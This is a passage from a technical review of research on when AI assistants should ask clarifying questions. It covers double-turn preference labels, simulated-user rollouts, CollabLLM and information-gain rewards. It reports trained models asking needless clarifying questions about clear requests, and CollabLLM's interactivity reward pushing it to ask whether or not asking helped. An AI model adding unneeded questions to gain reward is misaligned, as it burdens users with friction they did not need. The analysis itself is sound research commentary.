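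Participants who wanted changes wrote down what they would ask for, but the assistant never replied. The experiment therefore compares a question with an uncorrected guess, and leaves out the chance to correct the guess, which is what makes guessing most attractive in the calculation above. To settle the dispute about raters, researchers would need to have some people correct the assistant's best guess and others answer a question first, then compare the time each group took and the final results.

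### When a wrong guess is expensive

Correcting a chat reply usually takes one sentence. The effort of correcting an agent depends on how much it does before the user sees the result. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, Claude worked for about 45 seconds or less in half of all turns before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. But by early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A question could easily be worth asking before a turn that long, even if it wouldn't be worth asking before a 45-second one.

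When people interrupted Claude as it worked, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude could probably have prevented some of these interruptions by asking a question earlier, but they also show that users can correct an agent without waiting for it to ask.

Experienced users seem comfortable working this way. New users let Claude act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Approving a step is different from answering a clarifying question, so this is only indirect evidence that they would rather correct a guess than have the agent ask. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code requires approval by default, so some of the increase in sessions without step-by-step approval may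 come from users adjusting their settings over time.

Wrong assumptions are relatively easy to correct in programming, because users can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Users in those fields are less likely to notice a wrong assumption, which makes asking more valuable in the calculation above.

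In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude judged that only 0.8% couldn't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. That suggests agents rarely need to ask just because an action is irreversible. But a reversible mistake, such as deleting a week's worth of files, can still take a lot of work to undo.

Anthropic doesn't report whether users were glad to be asked or whether Claude's questions improved the result. *Ambig-SWE* found large gains from asking, but its users were simulated.

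### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on when their models should ask clarifying questions, but the rules aren't evidence that users benefit or that the models comply.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the version dated October 27, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. To avoid such mistakes when acting on a user's behalf, OpenAI says, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

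An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a more general rule, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Under this rule, the assistant can answer and say what it has assumed instead of asking.

Anthropic's rules for Claude warn against asking too few clarifying questions as well as too many. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also lists asking clarifying questions "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the behaviors that would make Claude more annoying and less useful.

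Askell and colleagues also describe cases where Claude can manage without asking a question. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so Claude can offer more than one. A programmer probably doesn't want Claude to switch programming languages, even if they never said so. If a business has told Claude to use only formal English and a customer writes in French, Claude might reply formally in both languages, because the business may not have thought about French speakers. This last reply is a multi-reading answer, and the customer can easily skip the half they don't need.

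Both companies leave the model to judge when to ask. Terms like "appropriate", "genuine ambiguity" and "more than necessary" don't specify how likely or how serious a wrong guess has to be before the model should ask. Two raters could apply the same rule to the parking request and reach opposite conclusions.

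## Labelling a question after the user has answered it

If raters could answer a clarifying question and then read the assistant's next reply, they wouldn't have to guess whether the question was worth asking. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns* (Zhang et al., ICLR 2025) proposes collecting these judgments as double-turn preferences.

### From a question to a label

The method has five steps:

1. The assistant produces several candidate replies to a request, including clarifying questions and attempted answers.
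2. Several raters each decide what the request means and answer every clarifying question accordingly.
3. The assistant uses each rater's answer to write its next reply.
4. Each rater marks whether each candidate led to the answer they expected. An attempted answer needs no further exchange, so raters mark it as it stands.
5. Each candidate's score is the share of raters it satisfied. In any pair of candidates, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred reply for training.

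If *k* raters take part, *y*ᵢ is the answer that rater *i* expects, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the answer that rater *i* finally gets, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match exactly and 0 if they don't. For an attempted answer, every rater gets the same *ŷ*. If a question and an attempted answer have equal scores, Zhang and colleagues choose the attempted answer to discourage unnecessary questions.

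Zhang and colleagues' main example is the request "Who is the highest paid football player?" Two of the three raters mean soccer and expect Cristiano Ronaldo, while the third means American football and expects Joe Burrow. Their poster shows how the raters would mark four replies under each method.

| Reply | Single-reply label | Double-turn label |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cristiano Ronaldo | 2/3 | 2/3 |
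| B. Joe Burrow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C. Are you asking about soccer or American football? | 0 | 3/3 |
| D. Are you asking about a specific time period? | 0 | 2/3 |

With single-reply labels, neither question satisfies anyone because neither contains an answer, so reply A, Ronaldo, wins. With double-turn labels, question C wins because all three raters get what they wanted. Question D doesn't help because all three raters reply that they mean the current player. The assistant then names Ronaldo, which satisfies only the two soccer fans. D therefore ties with reply A, and the tie rule ranks A higher, so the final order is C, A, D, B.

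If all three raters had meant soccer, replies A, C and D would all have scored 3/3, and the attempted answer would have won under the tie rule. The same question can therefore win or lose depending on whether the raters mean different things.

Raters need to mark each reply separately instead of choosing between replies. If they had to pick A or C, the two soccer fans would probably pick A, which gives them the same answer sooner, and A would win two votes to one. This is the problem described earlier, where a question that is better on average still loses most comparisons. Double-turn scoring avoids it because a rater who is satisfied either way doesn't count against the question.

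But the score also ignores the inconvenience of being asked a question, except in a tie. Suppose 19 out of 20 raters mean soccer. Question C scores 20/20 and the Ronaldo answer 19/20, so the label favors asking, although 19 people would have to answer an unnecessary question. If the inconvenience *c* is 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the question would be worth 0.9 and the answer 0.95. A developer could correct this by subtracting *c* from every question's score.

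### An experiment with simulated raters

Zhang and colleagues describe the method in terms of human raters, but they simulated all the raters in their experiment. The requests came from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches for which up to five people each found a short answer in Wikipedia. For testing, they used AmbigQA, which covers some of the same searches but adds answers for other possible readings.

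They created one simulated user for each distinct answer to a request, so the football request would have two simulated users instead of three raters, and the Ronaldo answer would score 1/2. An interpretation of the request that only one person in a hundred has in mind therefore counts as much as the usual one if an annotator recorded it.

Some of the distinct answers don't reflect different meanings. When asked how much a 2004 Chevy Cavalier weighs, NQ-Open's annotators gave one answer in pounds and another in kilograms. Exact-match scoring counts these as different expectations, so it could reward an assistant for asking which unit the user prefers.

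The researchers used three small open models, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. They avoided the instruction-trained versions, which might already have been trained on the NQ-Open questions. They first trained each model to imitate 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4. Each model then generated six candidate questions for each new request. A user simulator answered them, a separate model gave the final answers, and the researchers used the resulting scores to make preference pairs for DPO.

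For comparison, they ranked the same six candidates with Starling, a reward model that scores each question without access to what follows. They also tried a variant of the double-turn method that ranks questions by how probable the expected answers become after the simulated user replies.

The test set contained 1,960 requests, 1,172 of them ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of the assistant's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the reference answers it gives). If a request has four reference answers, giving only one of them scores 40 out of 100. An assistant that asks a question gives one final answer to each simulated user, and it must be the answer that user wanted.

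| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-reply labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, labels from answer probability | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

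Double-turn labels raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over single-reply labels. Compared with imitation, single-reply labels barely raised the score for Gemma and slightly lowered it for Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that annotators struggle to identify useful clarifying questions when they label single turns.

When the researchers let the answering models give as many different answers as there were reference answers, the overall scores barely changed, so the advantage of asking isn't simply that the assistant gets to give more answers.

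The examples that a model imitates can matter as much as the labels. Half of the 8,000 questions distinguished between answers that people had listed, and the other half between answers that Llama 2 itself had produced. After double-turn training, Llama 2 scored 25.9 with only the first half and 32.8 with both. That difference is larger than the gain from switching labels. The difference was much smaller for Llama 3 and Gemma, possibly because the second half reflected Llama 2's uncertainties rather than theirs.

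### The single-reply comparison

The experiment doesn't test whether raters prefer an attempted answer over a clarifying question. Starling ranked clarifying questions only against each other, and the model trained on its rankings always asked. The results show that Starling was bad at choosing which question to ask, but a rater could be bad at that without being biased against asking. The researchers did train a model to choose between asking and answering, but only with double-turn labels. To test their explanation for why assistants guess, they could have had Starling rank the attempted answer along with the six questions, trained a model on those rankings, and counted how often it asked.

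Starling is also an imperfect stand-in for human raters, because GPT-4 made the judgments behind the more than 3.8 million comparisons it was trained on. Its developers, Zhu, Frick and colleagues, warn in its documentation, *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, that it is probably biased toward GPT-4's preferences, including longer replies. Those preferences may not be a useful guide when all the candidates are one-sentence questions.

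The double-turn labels also had the advantage of coming from the same kind of request as the test and using the known answers. Starling, a general-purpose reward model, wasn't given the possible answers. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from looking a turn ahead. A fairer baseline would show a judge the request and its list of correct answers, then ask which question is best, without continuing the conversation.

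### Gains on requests that were already clear

All three models improved more on unambiguous requests than on ambiguous ones, even though an unambiguous request has no second meaning for a clarifying question to rule out.

| Model | Unambiguous, single-reply labels | Unambiguous, double-turn labels | Ambiguous, single-reply labels | Ambiguous, double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 31.0 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 28.2 |
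| Llama 3 | 36.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Gemma | 33.9 | 40.7 | 25.7 | 28.6 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general, as well as helping them work out what the user means. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user's replies contain hints, since it has access to the answer it is supposed to receive. During testing, the researchers told GPT-4, which played the user, not to include the answer in its reply, and they counted a question as a failure if the exact answer appeared anyway. These precautions don't rule out replies that give away part of the answer.

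Their own examples of successful questions suggest that this sometimes happened:

- Asked when the *Sea of Monsters* movie came out, the assistant wanted to know whether the user meant the one released in 2013 or in 2022. The simulated user chose 2013, and the assistant gave the correct date, August 7, 2013. Without the exchange, the answering model had said March 2010. A real user who didn't know the year couldn't have helped in this way.
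- Asked who won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, the assistant asked which individual or organization had won it, which merely returns the question to the user. The reply mentioned "individuals", in the plural, and the assistant then named both winners instead of one.
- Asked how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia has, the assistant asked which islands the user meant. The reply referred to "all the islands and islets", and the reference answer is "607 islands and islet".

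Only a few examples suggest that hints caused part of the gain, and the researchers selected those examples to show successful questions. But this explanation would fit how they trained the models. Only about 10% of NQ-Open's training questions have more than one distinct answer, so about 90% of requests had a single simulated user. For those requests, the labels rewarded whichever clarifying question led the assistant to the one correct answer, and a question that drew out a hint would have done this very well.

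*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a check for a similar problem in its simulator, based on 667 simulated replies to each of two assistants. Between 20% and 31% of the replies contained at least two hidden details, but the assistant had asked for nearly all of them, so the simulator rarely volunteered information. However, the check looked only for stated details, so it would have missed a hint such as a plural noun that suggests two prizewinners.

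Simulators can also be given less information. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, also use AmbigQA, but for ambiguous requests they tell the simulated user the intended question instead of the answer. For unambiguous requests, their simulator still has the answer, and Zhang and colleagues' gains were largest on those requests. *Clarification Is Not Enough* uses a stricter simulator, which returns a prepared reply if the assistant's question means the same as a reference question and otherwise returns only "irrelevant". This leaves little room for hints, but it also rejects any good question that the dataset's creators didn't think of.

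Zhang and colleagues' experiment could be repeated with simulated users who know which question they mean but not its answer. If the gains on unambiguous requests disappeared, hints probably caused them in the original experiment. The gains of 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous requests are better evidence for double-turn labels, although hints could have contributed to those too.

### Choosing whether to ask

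An assistant that asks about everything would be tiresome, so the researchers also trained models to choose between asking and answering. For each request, they ranked the six candidate questions together with one attempted answer and applied the tie rule. The Llama 2 version asked a question for about 56% of requests, averaging 1.56 assistant turns. Its F1 was 24.3, better than always answering (21.1) but far below always asking (32.8).

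Some loss is inevitable when F1 doesn't penalize questions, but this loss is surprisingly large. Choosing at random for each request, with a 56% chance of using the model that always asks and a 44% chance of using the one that always answers, would score about 27.7 if F1 is an average over requests. The same calculation gives 31.5 for Llama 3 and 28.9 for Gemma. All three scores are higher than those of the combined models, which chose for themselves when to ask. Since the same separate model gave the final answer after every question, the combined models must have written worse questions, worse direct answers, or both.

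To isolate the decision about when to ask, the researchers kept the Llama 2 model's questions and answers but used three other methods to choose between them. The first chose at random. ProCoT prompts an instruction-trained model to reason about whether the request is ambiguous, and PPDPP uses a separate model trained to predict whether a question is needed.

| Who decides | Requests answered directly | F1 | Direct-answer accuracy | Ambiguity accuracy |
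|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44% | 23.4 | 55.4% | 52.1% |
| Model trained on double-turn labels | 44% | 24.3 | 61.9% | 53.7% |
| ProCoT | 35% | 15.6 | 60.1% | 49.2% |
| PPDPP | 46% | 23.9 | 57.7% | 59.0% |

Ambiguity accuracy is how often the decision to ask or answer matches AmbigQA's labels, where asking is right for ambiguous requests and answering is right for the rest. Direct-answer accuracy is stricter, counting answering as right only if the request is unambiguous and the model's direct answer is correct.

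The model trained on double-turn labels did best on F1 and direct-answer accuracy, but direct-answer accuracy and ambiguity accuracy both favor systems that ask a lot. About 60% of the test requests are ambiguous, so a system that asked every time would get an ambiguity accuracy of about 60%, higher than any method in the table. Llama 2 answered only about a quarter of the unambiguous requests correctly. Answering directly was therefore right for about 10% of all requests, so asking every time would give a direct-answer accuracy of about 90%.

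The fairest baseline is a model that asks equally often but chooses at random when to ask. The double-turn model beat this baseline by 6.5 points on direct-answer accuracy. In the same comparison, PPDPP was about four points better than random and ProCoT was slightly worse. So double-turn labels taught the model something about when to ask, but its decisions added only 0.9 points of F1.

The model may have learned less about which requests are ambiguous than about which ones it would answer wrongly. When a request has one simulated user, a question can beat the attempted answer only if the attempted answer is wrong and the answer after the question is right. Most of the training requests had one simulated user, so the labels mainly taught the model to ask when it would otherwise be wrong. This could explain why it beat PPDPP on direct-answer accuracy but agreed less often with people about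 which requests were ambiguous.

Zhang and colleagues see an advantage here, because their model avoids asking about an ambiguous request when it couldn't use the reply. Evidence suggests that models often can't use it. Baan and colleagues gave six models AmbigQA questions with the ambiguity already removed, the most a perfect clarifying question could achieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B improved only from 33.1% to 33.7%, because it often couldn't answer the clearer question either.

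### Later ways of scoring a question

Several later methods also judge a question by what happens after the user replies, but score it differently. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) labels a question as preferred if the model fails without it but succeeds after the reply, and as rejected if the model still fails. During training, the model writes new questions, which replace the stored preferred question if they lead to success and the stored rejected one if they don't. This keeps the labels matched to what the model can currently do.

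Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, object that Zhang and colleagues' labels give only "a binary signal". A DPO pair records which question did better but not by how much. Their alternative measures how much the user's reply increases the probability of the correct answer, *y*\*, according to a frozen copy of the model:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^{*} \mid \text{conversation with the reply}) - \log P(y^{*} \mid \text{conversation without the reply})$$

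A reply that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores log 3, or about 1.1, while one that raises it from 0.2 to 0.25 scores about 0.22. The method would reward a hint as readily as a real clarification. However, the simulated user in this study knew the intended question, which is safer than knowing the answer.

Li and colleagues teach the model when to ask by adding 0.3 to the reward if it asks about an ambiguous request. They subtract 0.3 if it asks about a clear request or doesn't ask about an ambiguous one. Someone must first label each request as ambiguous or clear, a step that double-turn labels don't require.

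On questions about financial tables, the larger model asked a clarifying question for 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Before this training, it never asked any. But only about 16% of the requests in that dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, around three in five of the model's clarifying questions were about clear requests.

The method in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* rewards a question for each missing detail it obtains and for the quality of the answer it leads to. It also subtracts a fixed amount for every turn, which accounts for the burden of an extra turn that double-turn scores leave out. The trained model asked about more than 88% of vague requests without asking too often about complete ones. It also did well on AmbigQA, which it hadn't trained on.

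### Collecting the labels from people

All these methods rely on simulated users. None of the papers collected double-turn labels for clarifying questions from people, so none can give a cost per label. The closest human studies each include some of what is needed to collect such labels.

Crowdworkers labelling *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, rated individual turns and then the whole conversation, then gave preference labels based on the combined scores. They could see what followed each reply, but the dataset isn't about clarifying questions.

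*RLHS* provides the best evidence that seeing the outcome changes people's judgments. In that study, 200 people asked a shopping chatbot about products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the chatbot. The buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again. At first, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome scored about the same, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. In the second round, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other scored 3.71. However, language models supplied the training ratings, and the study didn't involve clarifying questions.

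A double-turn rater would have less information than these shoppers, who were told whether the product was suitable. Someone who asks about the highest-paid football player can see whether the reply concerns the right sport, but may not know whether it names the right player. In the method Zhang and colleagues describe, raters judge whether the final reply fits their interpretation, but their simulation checked whether the answer was correct. Human raters would probably judge fit well but correctness poorly.

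In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people a recommendation that contradicted its own linked sources and another that broke one of the stated requirements. Six noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the contradiction. In their main experiment, people who had answered questions were more likely to accept flawed recommendations. Raters who answer a clarifying question might therefore be too lenient about the reply that follows, which would bias double-turn labels toward asking. No one has tested this with actual labels.

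Participants in the same experiment received £3.20, including a bonus, for a session with a median length of 17 minutes. Each session covered three decisions, so each conversation cost about £1.07 before recruitment fees. At that rate, a rough estimate for 10,000 requests with three raters and one clarifying question each is £32,000. Using six candidate questions, as Zhang and colleagues did, would bring the total to about £192,000. Short factual questions should cost much less, about 19 pence per conversation at the same hourly pay if a rater needs one minute to answer the question and judge the reply.

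With few raters per request, many ambiguities would also go unnoticed. If 10% of people have a different meaning in mind, the chance that at least one of three raters shares it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In the remaining cases, the raters prefer a good answer to an equally good question. AmbigQA's annotators, who deliberately searched for other readings, found 2.6 times as many answers to the ambiguous questions as NQ-Open's annotators had.

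Adapting Anthropic's procedure for HH-RLHF might be cheaper, because its crowdworkers wrote their own messages and already continued the conversation after choosing a reply. If they continued from both replies for one more turn before choosing, they would judge each outcome by what they had actually meant. The labels would still depend on how well the assistant used their answers, so a developer might have to collect new labels as its models improved.

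## Labelling a reply by simulating the rest of the conversation

Zhang and colleagues' method follows a clarifying question through one exchange, which is enough for a factual question with a short answer. Someone who wants help with an essay or a program may go back and forth with the assistant many times, and a clarifying question in the first exchange may not improve the assistant's replies until the third. To label replies in these longer conversations, developers have a language model play the user and continue the conversation with the assistant. Researchers call each simulated continuation a rollout.

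### Averaging over possible endings

The procedure starts from a conversation and a candidate for the assistant's next reply. The user simulator has a goal that the assistant can't see. It responds to the candidate, the assistant replies again, and they continue for a set number of turns or until the simulated user has what it wanted. A program or an AI judge scores the result, and the developer subtracts a charge for length. The same reply can lead to both good and bad conversations, so the developer runs several rollouts and averages them:

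$$\text{value}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[S(\tau_i, g_i) - \lambda\,\ell_i\Big]$$

Here *a* is the candidate reply, τᵢ is the *i*-th rollout, and *S* measures how well that rollout met the user's goal, *g*ᵢ. The length ℓᵢ is in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and λ is the penalty per token. A developer can use this average as the reward in reinforcement learning, or to rank several candidates and make preference pairs for DPO.

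Suppose a user asks for a file-renaming script but doesn't mention an operating system. One candidate reply is a Windows script, and the other asks which system the user has. The table shows three invented rollouts for each reply, with λ set to 0.0005.

| Candidate | How the rollout ends | Score | Tokens | Score minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows script | Windows user, script works | 1 | 400 | 0.80 |
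| Windows script | Mac user complains and gets a working script | 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Windows script | Mac user gives up | 0 | 600 | −0.30 |
| Question | Windows user answers, script works | 1 | 500 | 0.75 |
| Question | Mac user answers, script works | 1 | 500 | 0.75 |
| Question | User answers "my work laptop", script fails | 0 | 600 | −0.30 |

The question averages 0.40 and the Windows script 0.33, so the question becomes the preferred reply. Both led to a working script in two out of three rollouts, and they would have tied without the length penalty. The penalty favors the question here because a wrong script is long and the user has to read it. A penalty per question, instead of per token, would have favored the script.

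With only three rollouts, one lucky conversation can shift an average by 0.35, about five times the gap between these two replies. If the last user had named the right system, the question's average would have been 0.75. More rollouts reduce this noise, but halving it takes four times as many.

Two earlier projects used simulated conversations in simpler ways. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) had a language model write both sides of many conversations, then used reinforcement learning to train a dialogue agent on them. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had a model question simulated users and trained it on the questions that made a good final response more likely. Li and colleagues point out that STaR-GATE filters conversations by their results and doesn't credit each question separately.

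### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the full procedure to three kinds of task and then tested the resulting assistant with people. Their reward for a conversation *t* with goal *g* has three parts:

$$R(t \mid g) = S(t, g) + J(t) - \min\big(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1\big)$$

*S* scores the finished work against a reference solution. *J* is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging and interactive the assistant was. The last term is a penalty that grows with the amount the user reads and writes, up to a maximum of 1. λ is 0.0001 for documents, which vary a lot in length, and 0.0005 for code and math. Each candidate reply gets the average reward of three rollouts that run at most two turns ahead.

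GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to start out vague and make occasional mistakes. In the document task, the simulated user's goal was a document resembling a real article from the website Medium, and the score was BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches. The coding task was scored by the share of programs that passed their tests, and the math task by the share of correct solutions.

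The assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers compared several trained versions with the original model, both alone and with a long prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions. In the table, online DPO means the model being trained also took part in the rollouts that produced its labels.

| Assistant | Documents (BLEU) | Code passing tests (%) | Math correct (%) | Interactivity, by task (0–100) |
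|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Llama told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 / 41 / 52 |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 / 52 / 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the better baseline, with scores rising by two to four points. On the 200 math problems, the trained model solved 33 and the prompted model 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

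The gains in interactivity are much larger, but interactivity was part of the reward. The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so training pushed the model to ask whether or not asking improved the work. Under the formula as written, the rise in interactivity on documents, from 46 to 92, adds ten times as much to the reward as the rise in BLEU.

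A separate experiment on the document task matters most for the argument about single-reply labels. Wu and colleagues trained some models with rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead, and others with three rewards that scored only the immediate reply. One of these three combined task score, length and interactivity, so it differed from the main reward only in not looking ahead. The models trained with rewards that looked ahead produced better documents, had shorter conversations and were more interactive. This is better evidence for looking ahead than the main results, although it covers only one task and AI judges did much of the scoring.

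They also compare the rewards on one coding request, in which a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply was a complete program that also put the text in lowercase and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked what the user needed. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program, while the rewards based on the next two or three turns strongly favored the questions. One example is weak evidence, but here a judge of single replies made the mistake that Herlihy and colleagues describe.

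CollabLLM kept asking clarifying questions on a new kind of task, but it wasn't much more selective than the original Llama about when to ask. Wu and colleagues trained it on code, then gave it questions about short stories from a benchmark called Abg-CoQA. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original Llama, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Li and colleagues put the share of ambiguous questions in this benchmark at 22%. With that mix, about 35% of CollabLLM's requests for clarification would have been on ambiguous questions, compared with 32% for the original Llama and 50% for GPT-4o, which rarely asked.

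Turning these scores into preference pairs can also bring back the earlier problem, where a guess wins most comparisons but is worse on average. Each training conversation has one hidden goal, such as a particular article, and a guess that happens to match it beats a clarifying question because it is quicker. PPO avoids this because it uses the size of the reward, not just which reply won. The problem is probably smaller in writing tasks, where a first draft seldom matches everything the user had in mind.

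### CollabLLM with human users

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked with the original Llama, the prompted Llama or CollabLLM, without knowing which. They rated the assistant every three turns, and the document and the whole interaction at the end.

People gave CollabLLM's documents an average of 8.5 out of 10. About 57% of its users rated the document very good (9 or 10), compared with 39% of the original Llama's users. The paper's headline figure of a 17.6% increase in satisfaction seems to be the difference between these two percentages. CollabLLM's users also finished 10.4% faster than the original Llama's users and 15.6% faster than the prompted Llama's.

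One participant liked that CollabLLM raised things "you never thought of", while another complained about having to repeat information. People who used the prompted Llama complained that it kept asking the same questions. So asking more questions was not enough to please people, and the training seems to have taught the model something that the prompt didn't.

However, the conditions favored an assistant that asks questions. Before starting, participants had to write notes on at least six questions about their document, such as who the detective in their story was, so they had answers ready when the assistant asked. The main attraction of an attempted answer is that the user can take a good first draft and leave, but participants couldn't do this because they had to complete at least eight exchanges.

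The study also can't separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of extra training. Microsoft's summary for general readers, *CollabLLM*, describes the original Llama as a baseline trained with single-turn rewards. But the CollabLLM model had extra training in long conversations, including ones about documents. A cleaner comparison would have given some participants a model with the same extra training but with rewards for immediate replies, like the ones in the document experiment.

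### Rewards for what the answer reveals

The result of a long conversation doesn't show which questions helped. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to mark objects in videos. A user might ask for "the red car" when several cars match. When the model was rewarded only for the final result, it often stopped asking too early or repeated uninformative questions.

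They added a reward for narrowing down the candidates. If the request fits *N*₀ objects at first and *N*ₖ after the last question, this reward is

$$\frac{\log_2 N_0 - \log_2 N_K}{\log_2 N_0}$$

Narrowing eight candidate cars to two earns the model a reward of (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. To discourage repetition, the model also receives a reward equal to the fraction of its questions that ruled out at least one candidate. An AI judge estimates how many candidates remain after each answer.

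Most requests don't come with a countable list of meanings. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead measure how much an exchange increases the probability that a language model assigns to a written description of the user's true goal. If the description has *L* tokens, *g*₁ to *g*_L, the reward for question *Q* and answer *A* after conversation *x* is

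$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log P(g_j \mid x, Q, A, g_{<j}) \;-\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log P(g_j \mid x, g_{<j})$$

Here *g*₍<ⱼ₎ is the part of the description before token *j*. Dividing by *L* keeps long goals from producing larger rewards than short ones. The reward is exactly zero when no question is asked, and it can be negative when a question leads to distracting information. During training, the average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15, which means an exchange typically made each token of the goal about 16% more likely.

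Deng and colleagues used this reward to train a small model that watches a customer service agent and decides when to question the customer. Across five different agents, it raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. An untrained model more than four times its size lowered the success rate to 23.0% in the same role.

They also trained a version with a reward from an AI judge of question quality. With the Qwen3-8B agent, this version matched the main one on retail tasks, at 18.3%. On airline tasks, which neither version had trained on, it succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the main version and 14.3% with no questions. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the gap between the two versions is about five tasks. But it fits the argument that judges have trouble recognizing a useful question without seeing what it leads to.

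Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, combines the information gain and the reward for timing described earlier with the F1 score of the final answer. They limit each gain to between −0.5 and 2, so a single reply can't dominate the total, and multiply it by 0.3. Removing parts of the reward shows what each one does on the questions about financial tables:

| Reward | F1 | Asks when ambiguous (%) | Asks when clear (%) |
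|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Without the reward for timing | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

In the last row, the starting model never asked clarifying questions, and rewarding good final answers hardly changed that. Rollouts of any kind can measure the value of a question only if the model sometimes asks one. If it never does, a developer has to introduce questions another way, such as by giving the model examples to imitate or rewarding it directly for asking.

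The high rate of needless questions in the first row isn't inevitable either. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, it asked clarifying questions in response to 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, and scored nearly as well. All these figures come from single training runs, so some of the differences between rows and between models may be due to chance.

An answer can also tell the agent something about the user without helping it make a decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers can't affect the choice, but asking when the user has to arrive can settle it.

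They therefore measure what a question adds to the result. From the same point in a conversation and with the same hidden goal, they run some rollouts in which the agent asks a particular question and others in which it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is

$$\text{value of asking} = \bar{U}_{\text{ask}} - \bar{U}_{\text{carry on}}$$

where each *Ū* is the average result of one set of rollouts, minus any charges for the interaction. If the agent would have succeeded anyway, or would have asked the question itself a turn later, the value is close to zero. A separate small model learns to predict this value, and in use the agent asks the most valuable question only if the prediction is positive. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method had the highest average score in all ten test settings, and beat the best alternative by 13.2 percentage points on a travel planning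 task.

Predicting the value also saves computing, because the finished agent doesn't have to simulate anything before it asks. Training still requires many rollouts, though. For CollabLLM's 2,303 turns of document training data, comparing two candidates per turn would take up to about 27,600 simulated exchanges. CIGAsk's larger model took about 22 hours on eight H100 processors. At rental prices of a few dollars an hour per processor, this comes to less than $1,000, plus the fees for GPT-4o, which played the user. Even with those fees, simulation is probably far cheaper than paying people for double-turn labels, which is a major reason developers use it despite its flaws.

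### A model that did better by never asking

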